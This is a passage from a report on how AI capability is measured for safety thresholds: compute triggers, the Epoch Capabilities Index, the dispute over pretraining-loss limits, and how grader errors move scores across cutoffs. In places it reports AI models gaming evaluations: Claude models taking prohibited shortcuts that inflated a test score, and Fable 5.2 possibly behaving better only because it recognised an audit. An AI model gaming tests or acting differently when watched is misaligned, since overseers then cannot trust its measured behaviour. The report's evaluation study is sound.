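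- the number of registered end users

The benchmark criterion also covers how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The annex doesn't specify a benchmark, a minimum score or a test harness. Article 51 allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the law gives it.

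A provider could naturally use benchmark results in its argument, since the definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and it scores far below the leading models on tests of science, programming and mathematics. The company could submit those results as evidence that the compute was a poor guide to the model's ability. A company announcing a product wants a high score, so it has good reason to find and fix a grader that rejects right answers. Here a low score would help its case, so the Commission would need to know how the company had prompted and graded the model.

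### Placing models and tests on one scale

A single benchmark can measure progress only while its questions are hard enough. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to track models across generations. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical technique that can place test takers and tests on the same scale.

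The technique comes from educational testing, where pupils may sit different exams but still need comparable marks. In the version for AI, which Ho and colleagues introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how quickly scores on it rise with capability. The model's expected score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

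A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. If its capability is far above the difficulty, the expected score approaches 100%.

As an invented example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and the first has a difficulty of 130. Model A scores 73% on the first, which places A at 140. A scores 27% on the second, so the second must have a difficulty of 150. Model B takes only the second benchmark and scores 50%, which places B at 150. The scale puts B ten points ahead of A and predicts that B would score 88% on the first benchmark.

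In practice, the software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, looking for the values that best reproduce all the reported scores. Not every model has to take every test, but enough models must take more than one to connect the tests. In the example, model A connects the two tests. If a harness marks too many of A's answers wrong on one of them, the estimated distance between the tests will be wrong, and so will B's position.

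Under the formula, a one-point gain in benchmark score also adds more capability when the score is near the maximum. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points of capability, while a rise from 96% to 97% adds 3. A single score near the maximum has limited influence because the fit draws on many benchmarks, but the example shows why the index needs hard tests to measure the best models well.

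Epoch AI publishes a 90% confidence interval with each score on its index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3, so the two intervals overlap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, with an interval almost 7 points wide.

After the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest score on the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro is about as wide as half a year of progress at the faster rate.

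### Using the index to look for acceleration

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones. The choice of benchmarks affects the distances between models. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 on Epoch AI's version and 142.5 on Anthropic's, while o3 scores 147.1 and 149. The gap between the two models is therefore 4.4 points on Epoch AI's version and 6.5 on Anthropic's.

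Anthropic watches for a faster rise in its models' capability scores, which could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A straight line fitted to the scores of eight Claude models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year. The next general release, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about one point above the line, within the trend's margin of error. But Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had shown a much larger jump.

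That jump has several possible explanations. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that a single model should hardly change the estimated trend, and that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may just have caught up. The company may also have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Models may instead be learning general skills that help on many agent benchmarks at once. Finally, AI tools could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress was now three times as fast, but Todd doesn't think this happened.

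In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer makes a related argument. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their pace doubled in late 2025. On this view, large-scale reasoning training sped up each company's progress once, at different times, and Anthropic's later change needs no further explanation. The index can show that the pace of improvement has changed, but not whether reasoning training or AI doing research caused the change.

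Scores still rose quickly later in 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August, a rate of about 28 points a year, though two models are a weak basis for estimating a rate. The later Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on data that Anthropic published in December. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3.

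In the same data, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2. But Anthropic tested its own models with the best settings it had and OpenAI's models with publicly available settings, so some of the gap may come from the difference in set-up. The trend within Anthropic's own models avoids this problem if the company has used comparable settings throughout.

Outsiders can only partly check such claims. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data and could publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this protected information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

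Measuring whether AI progress has accelerated requires a scale on which every step is the same size, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index converts scores to a common scale, but its units depend on a formula and a choice of tests, and there is no independent way to check that the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 170 to 180. An apparent acceleration may therefore come partly from the scale. This matters less if a company only wants an early warning that something has changed and then looks for the cause.

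### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about which measure should govern the pace of AI development. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use that measure to inform shared safety standards.

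Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen before. For a text with tokens t₁ to t_N, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

The loss L is the negative log-likelihood used in likelihood scoring, averaged over the tokens. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as e^L when the logarithm is natural. A lower loss means better predictions. Nobody has to extract an answer or compare it with a key, so the grading errors described in earlier sections can't affect the loss.

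Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The article describes an arrangement in which developers would agree on what Pachocki calls "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

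Pachocki argues for loss because it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. A lab can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Loss might therefore warn of abilities that no existing test covers.

Pachocki also published loss figures for OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR, where the three researchers work, found no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index, according to 机器之心. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't always bring the same gain in measured ability.

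Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss can't measure anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. The table combines the two companies' loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
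| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss usually shows the least a model can do, not the most. The OpenAI and Anthropic losses are not comparable because each company measures loss in its own units and on its own data, which for OpenAI is a sample of its own code.

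The second drawback is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To get a lower index score, the lab would have to release a worse model or lie about the results, which an auditor could discover more easily. Kaplan's argument holds only if the auditor can inspect how the lab ran the benchmarks, since a badly chosen length limit or extraction rule can also lower a score without changing the model.

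Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in just one can teach a model to pursue a higher score. In the company's automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four models trained at about the same time, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the audit.

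OpenAI is concerned that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects monitoring models to improve too.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit on loss might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, index scores rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If this also applied to the leading closed models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially since labs under such a limit would put more effort into the other stages of training.

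Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that loss leaves out at least half of what matters and adds that it depends on both the data and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz still considers loss useful for tracking one company's models over time. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress in that period must have come from training after pretraining.

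Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add an index that scores finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three such measures for the public: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. A binding limit that used the index would again depend on prompts, extraction rules and judges.

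### Legal triggers based on compute

Many laws use training compute as their first test because it is easier to define than ability. Caputo (2025) observes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these laws largely assume that more advanced capabilities come from larger pretraining runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. A model's benchmark scores do not affect whether it crosses either threshold.

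Compute has become a less reliable guide, however. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, and some were among the most capable models in the world. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June 2026.

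A lower compute threshold would cover more models, but further gains in efficiency would eventually allow capable models to fall below it too. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold under Annex XIII. Benchmark results could help justify that designation, which would bring the model under the law's strictest rules for general-purpose AI. A provider whose model is above the threshold would cite benchmark results to seek an exemption from those rules.

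## What a grading rule does to a threshold decision

Suppose a company applies extra safeguards to any model that scores at least 60% on a biology test. Two models take the test, and the grader misreads their answers in different ways. The formula from the first section, s = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g, gives their scores.

| Model | True share correct | f | g | Measured score | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
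| Stronger | 64% | 0.10 | 0 | 57.6% | No |
| Weaker | 56% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 60.2% | Yes |

The stronger model stays under the cutoff because the grader rejects a tenth of its right answers. The weaker one crosses it because the grader accepts 12% of its wrong ones. Solving the formula for a shows how able a model really has to be to reach a cutoff c:

a = (c − g)/(1 − f − g)

The company's policy sets a single cutoff of 60%, but in effect the company holds each model to a different one. With the stronger model's error rates, a model must answer 66.7% of the questions correctly to score 60%. With the weaker model's error rates, it needs only 55.8%.

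### What each error costs

In safety work, missing a dangerous model is usually worse than a false alarm. If the company releases the stronger model without safeguards, someone may use it to make a weapon, and nobody can undo that harm. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model either.

A false alarm may lead the company to delay a release, pay for more tests, or install filters that also block harmless questions from biologists. After too many false alarms, staff could also learn to ignore the threshold.

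Let p be the probability that a model is truly above the cutoff. Safeguards are justified if p times the harm from a miss is greater than (1 − p) times the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, safeguards are justified whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A score of 57.6% from a grader known to reject right answers would easily justify them.

The consequences of a false alarm also depend on what the company does next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 separates "rule-out" tests, where a low score shows that a model lacks an ability, from "rule-in" tests, where a high score suggests that it has one. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, so after a false alarm the company usually only has to look for other evidence.

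When a high score is reassuring, as on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, a lenient grader causes the more dangerous mistake, rather than a strict one.

### Fixed cutoffs

If a company with a 60% cutoff replaces a grader that rejects 2% of right answers with one that rejects 10%, the measured score of a model with a true accuracy of 64% drops from 62.7% to 57.6%, which is below the cutoff. Every model with a true accuracy between about 61% and 67% also falls below the cutoff because of the change.

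A grading rule matters more to a threshold decision when the score is close to the cutoff. In November 2025, Anthropic published several Opus 4.5 scores that were close to their cutoffs and some that weren't. The last column below shows how large a change in grading would have moved each score across its cutoff.

| Test | Result | Cutoff | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, second suite | 0.604 | 0.6 | 0.7% less credit |
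| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 21 of 45 solved | More than half | 2 more solved |
| Virology planning with and without the model | 1.97 times the control group's score | More than 2 times | About 0.01 less for both groups |
| Bioinformatics | 0.732 | 0.623, human experts | 15% less credit |
| Virology questions with images | 47.7% | 22.1%, human experts | 54% of right answers rejected |

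The first three results are so close that chance alone could have decided them. Only a very bad grader could have reversed the last one.

### Comparisons between models

When a company compares a new model with one it already considers safe, a grader that wrongly rejects the same share of each model's right answers keeps their order but shrinks the gap. Suppose a gain of 5 percentage points triggers a fuller assessment. The old model's true accuracy is 50% and the new one's is 56%. If the grader rejects a fifth of the right answers, the models score 40% and 44.8%. The measured gain is 4.8 points instead of 6, so the company skips the fuller assessment.

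The comparison fails if the company takes the old model's score from an earlier report that used a better grader. If that grader rejected only 2% of right answers, the old model's published score is 49%, and the new model appears weaker at 44.8%.

In the virology trial from the table, experts with PhDs had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus, some with Opus 4.5 and some with only the internet. The model's "uplift" is the first group's average score divided by the second's. This ratio stays correct if the grader's only error is rejecting the same fraction of correct work in both groups, but accepting wrong work can distort it. Suppose 40% of the assisted group and 20% of the control group really succeed, an uplift of 2. A grader that also passes a tenth of the failures would report 46% and 28%, an uplift of only 1.64.

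A lenient grader who adds the same amount to every score makes the model look less helpful than it is, which is the more dangerous error. Anthropic's assisted group averaged 0.668, and the uplift ratio of 1.97 implies that the control group averaged about 0.339. If the markers had given everyone 0.01 less, the ratio would have been about 2.

Anthropic had set a second criterion of fewer than 4.5 critical errors per protocol, out of a possible 18. The assisted group averaged 5.8, so the trial missed this criterion by more than the first. Anthropic called both thresholds highly conservative, since a single critical error would probably make a protocol useless.

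### Trends

A developer watching for faster progress needs to use the same grading rule throughout. In an invented example, a developer releases a model every six months, and each is truly 4 points better than the last. The grader used for the first three models rejects 20% of right answers, and the new one used from the fourth model on rejects 2%.

| Model | True accuracy | Grader | Measured score | Gain |
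|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Old | 32.0% | |
| 2 | 44% | Old | 35.2% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 48% | Old | 38.4% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 52% | New | 51.0% | 12.6 |
| 5 | 56% | New | 54.9% | 3.9 |
| 6 | 60% | New | 58.8% | 3.9 |

Between the first and third models, the score rises by 6.4 points in a year. Between the third and fifth, it rises by 16.5, so progress seems 2.6 times as fast. An analyst who notices and excludes the jump will still find that later models improve more than 20% faster than earlier ones, because the old grader also made gains look smaller. A switch to a stricter grader would have the opposite effect and could hide a real acceleration.

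Something similar happened when METR changed the tasks behind its time horizons in early 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the new version added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and estimated much faster progress than the old version, in which horizons doubled every seven months. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5 minutes to 4, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's rose from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. Anyone who mixed estimates from the two versions would have seen GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improve by 37%, even though the model hadn't changed. METR changed the tasks and not the grading, but a new grader can distort a trend in the same way.

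### A doubling that depends on the analysis

Anthropic now has a safety threshold based on its rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses this threshold if Anthropic is progressing at least twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI doing research is plausibly the cause.

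In August 2026, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, it told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of its investigation, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the acceleration threshold.

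The available estimates don't settle the matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

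METR gives two explanations for that lower figure. One is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do, and the other is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. Scores that were too low would have the same effect as the change of grader in the example above. Suppose the index had risen by 13 points a year for 19 months and then by 24.7 points in one year, a ratio of 1.9. If the score at the end of the 19 months should have been 2 points higher, the earlier rate rises to 14.3, the later rate falls to 22.7, and the ratio falls to 1.6. There is no evidence that grading errors caused such a gap in Anthropic's scores.

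### Problems that evaluators found in their own tests

Anthropic describes one faulty grader in its report on Opus 4.5. In a test of AI research skills, the model has to make low-level code run as fast as possible. Two versions of the task prohibited certain shortcuts, but recent Claude models often took them when the test software repeatedly asked whether they could do more. The grader didn't reject the results, so the scores were "spuriously high".

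Anthropic stopped treating these two versions as reliable and kept a third that has no such restrictions. On the third version, Opus 4.5's best result was 252 times as fast as the original code. Its average was also above the cutoff of 100, so dropping the faulty versions didn't change the finding that the model had crossed it.

Low limits cause errors in the other direction, because a harness counts an unfinished attempt as a failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one of the institute's hacking exercises, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A company that tested the same models with a lower budget would have seen them all fail and might have concluded that they lacked the ability.

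Refusals can also lower a score, since a model that declines to answer a question about viruses gets no credit for what it knows. To account for this, Anthropic also tests versions of the model without its safety training and reports the highest score from any version, which is a cautious choice. If five versions are equally able and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. But taking the highest score can't recover credit for a right answer that the grader rejects every time.

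Companies also run the same biology test in different formats. Anthropic runs ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, as a multiple-choice test, and Opus 4.5 scored 90.7%. OpenAI's system cards report a version without answer options, in which the model has to write the correction itself. The two companies' scores therefore aren't comparable, and a human score from one version can't serve as the cutoff for the other.

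Anthropic uses a stricter kind of multiple choice for its virology questions with images. The model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect one, so guessing rarely succeeds.

### When code passes the tests but people reject it

Two studies by METR compare automatic grading with human review of the same work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none good enough to add to the project without changes.

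Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four didn't implement the feature correctly, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such tasks. So the model had done much of the work. However, the sample is tiny, and both projects have unusually high standards.

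A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, where the grader runs a project's tests on a model's bug fix. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 fixes by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 previously accepted human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

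Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points lower than the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. For a model that scores 60% on the tests, a gap of 24 points means a true rate of 36%. If the tests never reject acceptable work, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.24/0.64, or about 0.38.

Whether these are grading errors depends on the threshold. Many rejected fixes solved the problem but were badly written, and others broke something else or didn't work. Messy code may be enough to carry out a cyberattack, but code quality matters more for Anthropic's threshold on AI research, which is whether a model could fully replace a junior researcher. METR points out that, unlike human developers, the models had one attempt and no feedback, so better prompting might close much of the gap.

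The gap may also have been growing, which would make progress look faster than it is. Scores from the tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from the maintainers (standard error 5.5). METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when it counts only the best models of their time.

The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers wrote them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for acceptable fixes that had failed the tests and found them on only 1 of 27 issues. Opus 4.5 failed 24 of the 45 hard problems in Anthropic's version and needed two more passes to cross the cutoff. At METR's rate, about one of those failures should have been a pass. But with only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would be four or five problems.

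### Whether one grader can decide the outcome

None of these documents records a decision about safeguards that changed because someone corrected a grader. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since companies rarely publish the responses an outsider would need to check the grading. The close calls show that a small change in grading could have moved a score across a cutoff, but not that the decision would have changed as a result.

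Companies can reply that a different grading rule wouldn't change the decision, because they use many tests, leave a safety margin and rely on expert judgement. The decision on Opus 4.5 supports them. The model scored 0.604 on a suite of research tasks with a cutoff of 0.6 and passed most of the cutoffs in another suite, but Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold for AI research. The company had surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could replace a junior researcher. One team wrote the assessment, another reviewed it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the decision. A score of 0.596 would almost certainly have led to the same decision.

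Using many tests helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five tests has a 1 in 10 chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same faulty extraction rule, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Anthropic's biology tests are fairly varied in this respect. ProtocolQA, three related tests and the virology questions are multiple choice, but the company also used long tasks for agents, the trial with experts, and conversations where specialists looked for dangerous advice.

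How a company combines the results also matters. For ProtocolQA and the three related tests, Anthropic considers the threshold reached only if a model matches human experts on all four. Opus 4.5 did so on three but fell short on the fourth, which asks about figures from scientific papers. Under this rule, a single strict grader can keep a model below the threshold however well it does on the other tests. Treating the threshold as reached when a model crosses the cutoff on any one test would prevent this but cause more false alarms.

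A safety margin works if it is larger than the grading error. A grader that rejects up to 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones will give a model with a true accuracy of 60% a score of at least 54%, so an alarm set at 54% would catch it. The stronger model in the opening example scored 57.6%, so it would have triggered the alarm. But in the comparison with human markers described earlier, pattern matching rejected about 38% of Llama's right answers on GSM8K. To allow for an error that large, the company would have to set the alarm at 37%, where many harmless models would trigger it.

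Evaluators have to rely more on expert judgement as models become too capable for the tests to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model after Opus 4.5, Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey that METR criticised. Anthropic asked 16 employees how likely it was that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

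METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the employees whose answers implied a low risk. It reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds, although one never directly answered the question again. This is the clearest documented case of someone reinterpreting answers after seeing them and so changing a result that a threshold decision relied on, though the answers came from people, not a model.

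METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It also agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic's policy required a sabotage risk report for any model above the AI research threshold. After Opus 4.5, the company promised to write one for every future model that is clearly more capable, whether or not it crosses the threshold. For those models, a score just above or below 0.6 doesn't affect whether a report is required.

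In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold or find a reason to ignore the result if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model that stays below a threshold as though it had crossed. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count.

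## Measuring, correcting and reporting the effect of grading

An evaluator who has kept a model's responses can regrade them under different rules to test how far the score depends on the grading rule, without running the model again. Readers can do the same if the evaluator publishes enough detail. Parupudi released every model's marks on every question under all 26 configurations, and anyone can use these marks to recompute the study's rankings in about ten seconds.

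### Grading saved responses again

The evaluator first saves each response in full, with the prompt and the reason the model stopped. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says testers should also keep the judge model's output, the version of the tested model, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the code and all scoring settings.

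Next, the evaluator grades the saved responses under several defensible rules. For mathematics, these might be a strict text pattern, a lenient pattern combined with Math-Verify, and a judge model with the answer key. The evaluator could also ask each model to restate its answer. The evaluator should choose the rules before seeing the final scores, since it is easy afterwards to settle on one that favours a preferred model. The network's guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and other settings, and reporting scores only on the rest.

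Under each rule, the evaluator sorts the responses into four groups. In this invented example, two models have the same score for different reasons.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer found | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 70% | 12% | 16% | 2% |

If the answers marked wrong really are wrong, a better rule and a higher length limit could raise A's score to at most 72% and B's to at most 88%. For the cut-off responses, Verma recommends publishing the length limit, the typical and longest response lengths, the share of responses that hit the limit, and the conditions that make a model stop. For reasoning models, the evaluator should also count thinking tokens separately from answer tokens where possible.

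Fake responses can reveal faults that don't show up in a list of scores. Manik and Wang discovered that their version of TruthfulQA had the correct answer in position A for all 500 questions, so a program that always answered A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, it would have scored 23.8%. An evaluator can test a judge model by submitting an empty response or a single punctuation mark. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Llama-3-70B accepted such symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

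Regrading can't reveal errors that arise while the model is writing. To test a different prompt, length limit or set of option labels, the evaluator has to run the model again. The software that runs the model can also affect accuracy. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same prompts and settings.

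### Having people check a sample

When two grading rules give different results, someone has to read a sample of the responses to find out which rule is right. The sample should include both accepted and rejected answers. Someone who reads only rejected answers can find only correct answers that were marked wrong, so every correction will raise the score.

A random sample may contain too few accepted or too few rejected responses. If the grader accepts 95% of the responses, a random sample of 100 will include only about five rejected ones. The evaluator can instead check a fixed number from each group and scale up the results to the group's full size. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 responses from a model that scores 60.2%, like the weaker model in the previous section.

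| Grader's verdict | Responses | Checked by people | Errors in the sample | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 602 | 100 | 9 | 54 |
| Wrong | 398 | 100 | 3 | 12 |

The model really answered about 602 − 54 + 12 = 560 questions correctly, or 56%. The false-negative rate, f, is 12 out of 560, or 2.1%, and the false-positive rate, g, is 54 out of 440, or 12.3%. Calculating the rates from the sample alone would give 3.2% and 8.5%, because rejected answers make up half of the sample but 40% of the test.

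High agreement between a judge model and people doesn't show that the judge is accurate. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time but detects no errors. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for the judges it tested. It recommends reporting kappa and testing a judge on at least two different kinds of benchmark. It also recommends measuring consistency and bias together, since a judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly consistent but biased.

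### Correcting the score

Solving the first section's formula, s = g + a(1 − f − g), for the true accuracy a gives the correction:

a = (s − g)/(1 − f − g)

For a score of 60.2% with f = 0.02 and g = 0.12, this is

a = (0.602 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.02 − 0.12) = 0.482/0.86 = 0.56

The corrected score is 56%. If people have already checked a sample of the responses being scored, the count in the table gives the same result without the formula. The formula is more useful when f and g come from an earlier set of labelled responses, such as the same model's answers to last year's questions.

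*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge model that labelled 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. The judge matched human labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so f is 12.9% and g is 3.2%. If the judge called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. A measured share below 3.2% would give a negative estimate, which the study sets to zero.

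### The margin of error after correction

The usual margin of error treats every mark as correct. A corrected score has two further sources of uncertainty, because f and g are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give this formula for the variance:

Var(a) = [s(1 − s)/n + (1 − a)²g(1 − g)/m₀ + a²f(1 − f)/m₁] / (1 − f − g)²

Here n is the number of responses the grader marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right responses in a separate set that people labelled. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The table applies this to the example, with 1,000 graded responses.

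| Human labels for estimating f and g | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| None, score left uncorrected at 60.2% | ±3.0 points |
| Both rates known exactly | ±3.5 points |
| 400 right and 400 wrong responses | ±4.0 points |
| 100 right and 100 wrong responses | ±5.1 points |
| 25 right and 25 wrong responses | ±8.2 points |

The uncorrected score has the smallest margin of error but is centred on the wrong value. With 100 labels of each kind, the corrected interval runs from 50.9% to 61.2%. This includes the 60% cutoff from the previous section, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model's true score is above it. Grading more responses automatically can't reduce the margin below 3.7 points unless people also label more of them.

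With few labels, people may find no grader errors, and the estimated error rate would then be zero. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error when they estimate each rate. They also recommend a short pilot with about ten right and ten wrong responses to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two. In the example, their rule gives about 1.6 wrong responses for every right one, because the grader makes more errors on wrong answers.

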